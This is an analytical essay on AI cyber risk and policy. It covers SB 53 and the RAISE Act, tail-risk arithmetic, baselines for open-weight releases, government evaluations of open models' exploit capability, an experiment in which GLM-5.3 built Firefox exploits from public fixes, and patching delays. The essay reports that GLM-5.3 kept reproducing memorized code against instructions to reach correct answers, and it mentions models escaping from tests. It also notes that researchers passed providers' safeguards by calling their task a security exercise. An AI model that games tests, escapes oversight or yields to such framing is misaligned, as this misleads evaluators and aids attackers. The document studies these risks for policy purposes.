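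California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put duties on AI developers, not on the operators of power stations or hospitals. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and it lists AI-enabled hacking among the legislature's concerns (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies. The RAISE Act defines catastrophic risk the same way (New York State Senate, *§ 1420. Definitions*, 2026). In November, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

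These laws come closest to the formal measures because they set a threshold x. They describe the probability only as a "foreseeable and material risk," which could mean one in ten or one in a thousand. They also treat a loss of $1.1 billion the same as a loss of $100 billion. The threshold is a political choice. An earlier draft of SB 53 set it at more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

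The definition also misses some of the disasters that worry infrastructure regulators. For cyberattacks, it covers a model acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision." If a criminal gang closely directed a model's attack on a power grid, the damage might not count, however large. A week-long blackout could cost billions in lost business without destroying $1 billion of property. It's also unclear whether an attack that spreads from one supplier to 1,000 hospitals counts as one incident or 1,000.

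Developers must report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days. Harm from a cyberattack generally counts as such an incident only if it results from a catastrophic risk, so developers probably don't have to report an attack that does $50 million of damage. Such near misses are among the few events that could help analysts estimate the probability of a disaster, and CIRCIA will require reports of them only when the victim is a covered operator.

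### Whether AI has to make the tail worse

The tail argument can justify duties on operators even if AI favors defenders on average. In the earlier example, the power sector has a 1 percent chance each year of losing $5.05 billion. Suppose a law requires operators to practice running the grid by hand and restarting it from clean backups, at a cost of $20 million a year. If this halves the loss in a disaster, it saves an expected $25.25 million a year.

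Suppose AI-assisted patching halves ordinary losses, from $50 million to $25 million. The sector's expected yearly loss falls from $100 million to about $75 million, a clear gain for defenders. The duty is still worth its cost because the disaster remains just as likely and costly.

This example gives no reason to think that AI raised the tail. The duty was worth $25.25 million before anyone used AI. What matters is how likely a disaster is now:

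| Yearly chance of disaster | Expected saving from the duty | Worth $20 million? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | $12.6 million | No |
| 1 percent | $25.25 million | Yes |
| 2 percent | $50.5 million | Yes |

If AI lowers the chance below about 0.8 percent, the duty costs more than it saves. How strict the rules should be therefore depends heavily on how AI affects rare, severe outcomes. The size of a possible blackout doesn't prove that AI favors attackers, because it doesn't show that AI made the blackout more likely or more damaging.

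Nagaraj and Lee make that stronger claim, concluding that AI agents are "offense-dominant at the systemic tail," though they may favor defenders elsewhere. One of their examples shows how both could be true. An attacker divides a fixed effort between attacks that defenders can detect and attacks that cause irreversible harm before anyone can respond. As defenders spend more on detection, the attacker shifts toward irreversible attacks, and the harm from those rises from 0.15 to 0.40, in arbitrary units. Their formula also implies that total harm falls, from about 1.08 to 0.40.

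I don't think this establishes that AI has raised the tail. The numbers are illustrative, as Nagaraj and Lee say, and the result depends on defenders using AI mainly to detect attacks. In the same model, AI that prevents attacks lowers the tail, and they count patching as prevention. Mozilla's large-scale software repair with Mythos Preview would therefore lower the tail, contrary to their general conclusion, at least where users install the fixes.

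In June 2026, leaders from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI was months away from dramatically speeding up cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. Such official warnings don't settle the question either, because faster attacks could mean more small losses, larger disasters or both.

### Cost, speculation and paperwork

Critics of infrastructure rules object first to the work they create. A utility hit by one cyberattack may have to report it to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026). Its staff would be filling in forms when they most need to restore service. Many commenters on the proposed CIRCIA rule asked for a narrower scope and a better fit with other reporting rules. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross replied that officials had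 paid "a lot of attention" to this in the final version, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The final version is not yet public, so nobody outside the government can check his claim.

A better answer to the cost objection is to give the heaviest duties to the operators whose failure would hurt the most people. Nagaraj and Lee would scale required prevention to how much risk a firm passes on to others. By that standard, a software company serving 2,000 clinics should face much stricter rules than a single clinic, even if their own expected losses are equal. A uniform rule that costs every clinic $100,000 a year would cost the 2,000 clinics $200 million a year without covering the software company they all rely on.

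The objection about speculative scenarios is harder to answer, because almost any rule looks worthwhile if the disaster it is meant to prevent is large enough. The scenario that Healey described involves $90 trillion in lost output. If it had a one in 10,000 chance of starting in a given year, preventing it would be worth up to $9 billion a year. If the chance were one in a million, preventing it would be worth up to $90 million a year. Analysts cannot determine from incident records which of these probabilities is more accurate.

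Supporters reply that a record without disasters is weak evidence of safety. In the power-sector example, ten years of records would contain no disaster about 90 percent of the time. Nagaraj and Lee add that past incidents come mostly from criminals who prefer easy, profitable targets, so these incidents provide little evidence about an attacker who wants to cause as much damage as possible. This is a good reason not to use ordinary crime to estimate the risk of a disaster. But the argument doesn't show that any particular disaster is likely, and a regulator could use it to defend almost any scenario.

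*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the wider problem an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early can lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed. Infrastructure regulators can partly avoid this dilemma by choosing duties that are useful in many scenarios. Tested backups, for example, help a hospital after a ransomware attack, a faulty update or a flood. NIS2 takes this approach by requiring protection against all hazards. A duty that is useful only if an AI-run attack takes down the national grid needs much stronger evidence.

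Rules can also reward paperwork, since an operator can write a good policy on software updates and leave its servers unpatched. SB 53 requires developers to describe their own risk thresholds, so a company could in principle publish a plan that is easy to follow. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Publication gives outsiders something to check, and SB 53 prohibits large developers from making misleading statements about whether they comply. That may be enough for AI companies whose technology changes every few months, but the argument for starting with transparency is less convincing for water utilities because regulators already know many of the measures that work.

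Regulators can test how well those operators perform. DORA requires some larger financial firms to let testers attack their live systems at least every three years. A health regulator could similarly require a hospital to work for a day without its main records system, then measure how long it takes to restore the data. A hospital might pass by sending patients to neighboring hospitals, so a regulator worried about a shared supplier would have to test those hospitals on the same day too.

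## How much does an open release add, and compared with what?

Two people who agree on everything GLM-5.3 can do can still disagree about how much its release added, because they use different baselines. A supporter of open release compares it with a world that already has other open models, and closed ones whose safeguards criminals sometimes get past, while someone worried about total risk compares it with a world that has none of these models. Better tests of GLM-5.3 wouldn't show which baseline to use.

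### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

A 2025 paper, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, names these comparisons. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper reviews AI developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about which baseline they use.

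Like Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, they worry that each new model can look safe against a post-AI baseline, which includes the risk from earlier models, while total risk becomes unacceptable. For example, if cyberattacks would cost a country $1 billion a year without modern AI, and ten open releases each raised the risk by 5 percent over its previous level, the annual cost would reach about $1.63 billion, assuming it rises in proportion to risk.

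| Release | Yearly loss afterward | Increase on a post-AI baseline | Increase on a pre-AI baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $1,050 million | 5% | 5% |
| 2nd | $1,103 million | 5% | 10% |
| 5th | $1,276 million | 5% | 28% |
| 9th | $1,551 million | 5% | 55% |
| 10th | $1,629 million | 5% | 63% |

A rule that limited each release to a 10 percent increase over a post-AI baseline would allow all ten releases and the next hundred. A rule that limited the total increase over a pre-AI baseline to 50 percent would block the ninth.

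The arithmetic assumes that every release does net harm, so it isn't evidence that risk is rising. If each release instead helped defenders enough to cut the risk by 5 percent, ten releases would cut it by 40 percent.

A pre-AI baseline attributes the effects of the other nine releases to the tenth, although withholding the tenth would save only $78 million a year, not $629 million. The baseline also gets harder to estimate over time, because nobody can observe what cybercrime would have cost in 2026 without modern AI.

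The paper recommends that developers state which baseline they use, be more open about risk factors, and prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. Stating the baseline would take almost no effort, but reducing aggregate risk is much harder because no single developer controls it.

### Following a competitor

Some companies have written the post-AI comparison into their safety policies, which let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, accepts marginal risk as a sensible approach in general but criticizes this use of it.

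GovAI's first concern is that a company can easily misjudge a competitor's model and wrongly conclude that weaker safeguards would add no risk. Some harms, such as GovAI's example of bad health advice, also grow with the number of users, whatever competitors do. In cybersecurity, an assistant that writes insecure code does more damage if more programmers rely on it. GovAI also expects standards to erode. This could happen suddenly, if one company's decision leads many others to loosen their safeguards, or gradually, as small increases in risk add up unnoticed.

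Open releases make a sudden weakening of safeguards easier to imagine. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, so a strong open model will nearly always count as the competitor with weaker protection. Under the kind of provision GovAI describes, one such release could give several closed developers an excuse to relax their own safeguards at the same time.

The AI researcher David Krueger objects more broadly to using marginal risk as a standard. He imagines a laboratory whose poor safety practices create a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic, and argues that this would not become acceptable because another laboratory was equally careless. He also considers marginal reasoning anti-cooperative, because developers should be coordinating to avoid unacceptable risks instead of each taking the others' behavior as given.

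His practical objection is that a developer can make the marginal risk of each release as small as it likes by splitting its progress into smaller, more frequent releases. A release that would raise risk by 10 percent can become two that each raise it by about 5 percent. The total increase in risk that this standard allows also grows with the number of developers. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1 percent a month, it grows by about 10 percent in the first month and more than triples within a year.

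Krueger also argued that with only three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should be no more than three to ten times smaller than the total. He qualified this after a reader pointed out that several developers can each be sufficient to cause the same harm. For example, suppose that any one of three open models would let a criminal gang carry out a $100 million attack. If one developer withholds its model, the gang uses another. Each model's marginal harm is therefore zero, even though the gang couldn't carry out the attack if all three were withheld.

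### What one decision-maker controls

The standard reply is that a decision-maker controls only what its own choice changes. The developer of the third model can't prevent the $100 million attack, and if its model would also help some defenders, withholding it would leave people worse off.

Krueger's laboratory example doesn't refute this. The laboratory's carelessness adds nearly 1 percentage point to the chance of a pandemic each month whatever the other laboratory does, so it already fails a marginal test. The hard cases are the ones where one model can replace another, as in the gang example.

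But people who make the standard reply often calculate the difference without considering how other developers will respond. Suppose a release directly raises risk by 5 percent and has a 50 percent chance of leading two rivals to publish models they would otherwise have withheld, each adding another 5 percent. The expected increase is then about 10 percent. A marginal calculation should therefore include the kind of erosion GovAI describes, even though it is hard to estimate.

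The difference also depends on who is deciding. If a legislature could bind all ten developers in the earlier example before their first release, the marginal effect of its choice would be the whole $629 million. If it acted after the fifth release, it could prevent at most $353 million a year, because nobody can recall the first five models, and even less if some of the remaining developers were abroad. A post-AI baseline is right for a developer that can't influence anyone else, but it is misleading when a government uses that developer's figure to decide whether to have a rule at all.

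### How far open models trail closed ones

Using a post-AI baseline requires finding out what the available models can do. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) does this by matching each open model with closed models that performed about as well.

AISI gave the models 70 short tasks in areas such as exploiting websites and breaking cryptography, with five attempts at each. Eighteen of the tasks suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight usually required at least ten years of experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models released four months before it. V4-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

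AISI also tested whether models could carry out a whole attack on a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones." The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Based on this test and the short tasks, AISI puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

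AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from only a small set of simulated networks. AISI also couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or couldn't manage a long task. The true gap may be slightly smaller, since AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows that a gap of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. Combining several benchmarks, CAISI placed the model level with Opus 4.6, which is four months older. One of those benchmarks, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, then tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for 16 kinds of progress, from triggering a crash to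 running arbitrary code. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 percent, and Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent.

In July the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. It scored 32.2 percent on ExploitBench, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the leading models achieved the most serious outcome, an exploit that lets an attacker run any code on the target, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 achieved it for none. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack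 in one of ten attempts.

These results count against Uren's argument in June that open models made the debate over Mythos moot, because the best closed models were still far ahead a month later on the most damaging kind of exploit. The institutes could run only a selective set of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, which supports GovAI's point that a competitor is hard to judge.

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, narrowed the difference. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI, in an assessment published on September 17, found it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 could not complete any of Irregular's long attack scenarios. It often finished the reconnaissance or an early exploit but then failed to carry the attack through. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios. According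 to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, a closed model released eight months before GLM-5.3 was announced.

Anthropic's tests in September suggested a shorter lag. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at developing exploits. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased the capabilities available to malicious actors, but acknowledged that the model could also help defenders.

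The research group Epoch AI found a longer gap in October. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch's index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can construct exploits. For general ability, Epoch found an average gap of four months.

Six or seven months before August is January or February, before Mythos Preview existed, so Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview makes GLM-5.3 look more advanced than Epoch's does. The two groups used different tests, which may explain part of the difference. Mythos Preview was also about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch's index. After a jump like that, the lag can vary widely depending on whether an open model just matches Mythos Preview or falls just short.

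AISI returned to the question in December, using three new simulated networks with stronger security. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's newer model performed about as well as a closed model from June. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

| Open model | Test | Closed models it matched | Gap |
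|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Several benchmarks combined | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | About 15 benchmarks combined | The best of 6 to 7 months earlier | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three better-defended networks | Mythos 5 | 4 months to launch, 5 to open weights |

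These estimates agree fairly well, considering how much the tests differ. A defender can plan on roughly half a year before an open model matches today's best closed model, though the time is shorter on some tasks.

### One score against five baselines

The size of GLM-5.3's advance still depends on what it is compared with. Z.ai reported a score of 54.4 percent on ExploitBench.

| Compared with | Who could use it | ExploitBench score | GLM-5.3's difference |
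|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Anyone, as open weights | 24.4 | +30.0 |
| Kimi K3 | Anyone, if the weights came out as planned in July | 32.2 | +22.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | Paying customers, with safeguards | 40.7 | +13.7 |
| Mythos Preview | Vetted organizations | 57.2 | −2.8 |
| Mythos 5 | Approved users | 78.0 | −23.6 |

The earlier comparison with GLM-5.2 therefore makes the advance look larger than it was for anyone who could already download Kimi K3. A gang with no access to restricted models gained a lot from GLM-5.3, but an organization already using Mythos 5 gained little or nothing in exploit development. Differences of a few points mean little because different groups ran the tests, and CAISI's score for GLM-5.2 was three points below Z.ai's. But Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's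 *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

On one measure of finding flaws, however, the open model GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos 5, a restricted model only two months older. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai put GLM-5.3 at 84.5 percent on CyberGym and Mythos 5 at 83.8 percent.

Tests of this kind call for caution because a model can draw on memorized code. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Researchers reviewed successful runs with the help of an AI agent and found that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 percent of them. Even when told not to reproduce memorized code, the model repeatedly did so and used it to reach correct answers.

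A model that has memorized the original code can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions. Memorization helps much less with a real undiscovered flaw, because the memorized code contains the same flaw, and it doesn't help with a company's private software, which was not in the training data. GLM-5.3's test results may therefore overstate how useful it is for finding zero-days. Irregular saw the same behavior in closed models, so a comparison between models may be more reliable than either model's score alone.

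### Why a lag in months is not uplift

For a capability level c, the lag is

L(c) = date an open model reaches c − date a closed model reached c

Unlike marginal uplift, the lag doesn't measure harm, and a constant lag can accompany very different amounts of uplift. Suppose open models always trail the best closed models by five months. The next open release adds 5 points to what anyone can download if the closed models improve by 5 points on some test in that time, but 30 if they improve by 30. AISI found something like this in December, when the gap had broadly held but openly available models had become more capable.

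Measuring how far open models lag behind closed ones in ability leaves out the cost of using them. At advertised prices, AISI estimates that a full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $8,500 could make 100 attempts with Opus or about 185 with GLM-5.2. If each attempt had the same chance of success, the attacker could expect about 85 percent more successes with GLM-5.2. V4-Pro would allow more than 7,000 attempts, but it got less far into the network. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cost of using GLM-5.3 to build an exploit from a published Firefox fix at about $1,000.

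Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 look nearly identical in a table of lags, but Anthropic can monitor Opus and ban criminals from using it. An equally capable open model therefore adds much more for criminals whom a closed provider would have caught than for those who already evade detection.

**Skill.** AISI's network test measures how far a model gets alone. When GLM-5.2 stops at step 11 of 32, a professional attacker can take over and finish the attack, while a beginner probably can't. The test also starts after the attacker has some access to the network, so it leaves out the work of getting in. A small improvement in the model could help beginners greatly if it carried them past the step where they usually fail, but it wouldn't help them if they usually fail before reaching the steps where the model improved.

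Saxe describes a criminal economy that already has markets for cyber-weapons and brokers who sell access to hacked networks. He thinks no single task holds most of that economy back, though private AI agents that help with many tasks could transform it. Suppose a gang pays a broker $3,000 for access to a company and then extorts $500,000. If an open model finds a way in for $100, the gang saves $2,900, but the company still loses $500,000. The model adds to the harm only if the savings lead to more attacks, or if it gets the gang into companies that brokers couldn't.

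### From capability to harm

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), tries to supply what a lag leaves out. The project comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on measuring AI risk. It covers nine attack scenarios, including ransomware and the disruption of infrastructure. For each one, the researchers estimate the yearly economic damage from four factors:

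expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers estimate the chance of success by dividing an attack into steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Suppose an attack has five steps and an attacker has a 50 percent chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is about 3 percent. A model that made one step certain would double that to 6 percent, while a model that raised every step to 60 percent would bring it to 8 percent. So modest help with many steps can matter more than mastery of one. If the first step is gaining access and the attacker already buys it from a broker, a model that perfects that step adds nothing to the chance of success.

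The four factors also multiply together. Suppose 200 gangs each make 10 attempts a year, succeed 2 percent of the time and do $500,000 of damage per success. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If AI raises each factor by 20 percent, the harm more than doubles, to $41.5 million.

Murray and colleagues use a pre-AI baseline, in which attackers use no AI or a negligible amount. They built it from threat intelligence, past cases and expert review, then asked how each factor would change as AI improved on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine security experts made estimates for one scenario, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. Language models acting as experts supplied estimates at larger scale. The researchers combined the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation, which draws thousands of random values from the ranges given to show how widely the results vary.

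In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available at the time raised estimated harm above the baseline. Estimates that assumed AI could reliably do every task in the two benchmarks were significantly higher still. AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, and no single factor explained most of the increase. GLM-5.3 is much stronger than the open models of 2025, so the higher estimates are probably more relevant now. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

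Their result supports the claim that AI as a whole has added to the risk of misuse, but it doesn't measure what one more open release adds. To measure that, an analyst would have to run the same calculation with and without the release. In the gang example, suppose existing models have already raised yearly harm to $41.5 million, and a new open model increases the chance of success from 2.4 to 2.5 percent. Harm is then $43.2 million, which is $23.2 million above the pre-AI baseline, but the new release accounts for $1.7 million of that increase.

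Nobody has published such a pair of estimates for GLM-5.3. The expert study suggests they would be weakest on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, because the experts disagreed much more about these than about the chance of success. Benchmarks mostly provide evidence about the chance of success. But an open release also makes attacks cheaper and removes the developer's ability to ban users, so much of its effect may come through the number of attackers and attempts.

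## How long the transition lasts and who is exposed during it

A forecast that AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers is of little use in deciding what to do this year unless the transition is short or something limits the harm during it.

Suppose AI adds $10 billion a year to a country's losses from cyberattacks during the transition, then saves the country $5 billion a year afterward. The savings would take four years to offset the added losses from a two-year transition, and twenty years to offset those from a ten-year transition. A business that goes bankrupt after an attack in the first year would get none of the savings.

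Forecasts of how long the transition will last vary widely. Experts interviewed for Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) expected attackers to benefit before defenders for the next two to three years. Tucker (2026), in *Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it*, quotes security professionals who expect to be finding and patching holes "forever." Both could be right, since people might keep fixing flaws forever while losses stay low. These are guesses, but there is better evidence on how quickly each side can act.

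### The Firefox experiment

A published fix can help attackers because it shows them where the flaw was. They can use that information during the patch gap, the time between when a fix becomes visible and when it reaches users. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* that Mozilla publishes Firefox fixes in the browser's source code, described as ordinary improvements, before it ships the version that contains them.

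*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could take advantage of this gap. The researchers wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. For each Firefox release, they gave the model the browser, a few simple tools and only information that was public on release day. They told it to look for security fixes that the release did not yet include, then let it work alone for up to 48 hours. To succeed, it had to build a web page that could steal a file from a visitor's computer.

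GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, using about $1,000 of computing per version. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's, stopped them.

The $1,000 is the cost of an attack once everything is set up. Epoch spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment, or about $17,000 for each of the six releases. A criminal gang could spread its setup costs over many more releases, but its first attack would cost far more than $1,000.

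Similar attempts on Chrome failed after the researchers had spent around $100,000 on computing. Ament and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open model might have succeeded. But the failure does mean that the Firefox result may not apply to every browser.

The six successes are also not independent evidence, because all the attacks on the most recent versions depended on the same additional, unpublished flaw, which the model found again in every attempt. Epoch reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on October 27. The researchers expect the fix to make similar attacks harder. They also say they make no claim about how open models will affect the overall balance between offense and defense. They measured what an attacker could do in two days, but did not estimate how many people would try or how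 much damage they would cause.

This part of the transition could be short for browsers. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, so an attacker who starts on release day and needs two days has about five days left before the next update. Mozilla could remove most of that time by keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, as Ament and colleagues recommend, or by shipping them sooner. According to Cornelißen, the researchers are more worried about routers and phones because updates for those devices often take weeks or months to arrive. Keeping source code private may not protect these products for long. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can identify flaws from Windows updates without the source code, though Epoch has not tested whether open models can do the same.

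Attackers can already move quickly. Markovic (2026), in *OpenSSH flaw exploited in the wild just hours after disclosure (CVE-2026-123158)*, reports that in November attackers began exploiting a flaw in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely, within nine hours of its disclosure. Hido Cohen of the security company Dream told Axios that another attacker built a working exploit and aimed it at government customers in nine hours. Speed alone doesn't prove that attackers used AI in either case, but many organizations would need longer than nine hours just to approve a patch.

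### What Glasswing found and what maintainers fixed

Project Glasswing provides the best public figures on how quickly fixes follow discoveries. The table compares Anthropic's counts for open-source software in May and November. The May figures come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and from dashboard text quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The November figures come from the current dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

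| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Patches installed by users | No figure | No figure |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6 to 12 percent, while the number still waiting roughly tripled.

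The dashboard's count of 629 patches is almost three times the 217 fixes that Garrity found in Anthropic's ledger. In September, he had already noticed a mismatch between the dashboard's 421 patches and the ledger's 202 (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). The ledger reveals the details of a finding only after its disclosure window closes, which may account for some of the difference. The trend also depends heavily on the source. Garrity's conclusion that fixes had "stalled," quoted by Poireault, rests on the ledger, while the dashboard gained 208 patches between September and November.

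Even the higher count shows a serious delay. In May, Anthropic attributed the low number of patches partly to most reports still being within its 90-day disclosure window. By November, all 1,596 flaws it had reported by May were well past 90 days. Even if the 629 patches each fixed a different one of those reported flaws, maintainers had patched only 39 percent of them. Some of the rest were probably not real flaws, since Anthropic had sent 1,129 reports without checking them, at the maintainers' request.

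At the past two months' rate of about 26 patches a week, maintainers would need more than three years to deal with the 4,458 outstanding reports, even if no new ones arrived. That is a rough upper estimate, because some reports are mistaken and Anthropic misses some patches. Many findings are also less urgent than they first appear. In September, among findings with both ratings in the ledger, Claude had rated 91.5 percent as high or critical in severity, and maintainers 51.3 percent.

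Open-source maintainers are slow to patch flaws, and some asked Anthropic to report them less quickly to allow time for writing patches. Companies can fix their own code much faster. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the dashboard also leaves out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products, and nobody outside those companies can tell how much that is.

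Anthropic cautions that a maintainer's patch may not be widely installed. A study by the credit-rating company Moody's gives some idea of the further delay. Organizations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting and 107 days to patch others, according to Poireault (2026) in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*. The data are from February, before Mythos Preview, so these times may have changed.

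Anthropic found that maintainers who fixed a high- or critical-severity flaw took two weeks on average. Adding the median installation time of 107 days gives about four months. That is at the short end of the lag AISI measured between closed and open models, so a typical fix might reach users just before attackers can download an equally capable model. But this estimate leaves out the time a finding waits for review, and half of all installations take longer than 107 days.

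In September, Fasano and colleagues judged that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. By then, maintainers had fixed some serious flaws, but most of the reported ones were still unfixed.

### Organizations that patch slowly

Some organizations would stay exposed even if maintainers fixed every vulnerability promptly. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call them trailing-edge organizations. They depend on old software, have few security staff and struggle to install patches quickly. Murphy and Stone think much of the debate about AI and cybersecurity overlooks them because it concentrates on companies like Google, which can quickly turn new research into better defenses.

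They first explain why these organizations have survived so far. There are far more vulnerable companies than skilled attackers, and each attack has needed people at many stages. A small company could therefore spend little on security and reasonably expect not to be attacked. AI could make that expectation unreasonable by replacing some of the skilled labor that attacks require.

Suppose a criminal has a 2 percent chance of extorting $100,000 from a small company, so an attack brings in $2,000 on average. If the attack takes $5,000 of skilled labor, the criminal would lose money on average and leaves the company alone. If AI lowers the cost to $500, the attack makes an average profit of $1,500. The company is now a target, along with thousands like it, even though its security is no worse than before.

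Murphy and Stone also expect AI to help attackers develop exploits sooner, so a trailing-edge organization that caught up with the best defenders of 2025 might still be too slow. Murphy and Stone doubt that most of these organizations will catch up even that far, because companies tend to raise security spending only after a successful attack. Even if the theory is right that defenders gain the advantage at high levels of investment, organizations that never invest that much won't benefit.

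Available data suggest that many organizations patch slowly. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40 percent had adopted two-factor authentication. Zorz (2026) reports in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* that 86 to 97 percent of unfixed high-severity and critical flaws were more than 90 days old in the security company Detectify's data on 1,293 firms.

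The Detectify figure shows that firms leave some serious flaws open for a long time, but not that they are slow to fix most of them, because old flaws accumulate. Suppose a firm learns of 100 serious flaws every month, fixes 95 at once and never fixes the other five. After two years it has 120 open flaws, and 105 of them, or 88 percent, are more than three months old.

There is less evidence that criminals have started attacking these organizations in much larger numbers. Moody's expects smaller companies to become worthwhile targets as attacks get cheaper, but it found no publicly documented criminal campaign on the scale of the incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models escaped from tests. It attributes this partly to high computing costs and restricted access to the best models, and expects both barriers to be temporary. GLM-5.3 has already made restricted access less of a barrier.

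Small organizations benefit when others, such as cloud providers, make fixes, but Murphy and Stone note that these organizations often run enough software and equipment of their own to need separate protection. According to Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, defenders of new software will have the advantage in the future, but many existing devices have no security team and some can't be patched.

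For those devices, the transition lasts until someone replaces them. If every new device were secure from 2027 on, and owners replaced 10 percent of the remaining old ones each year, 59 percent of the old devices would still be in use after five years and 35 percent after ten.

### Whether layers of defense can hold

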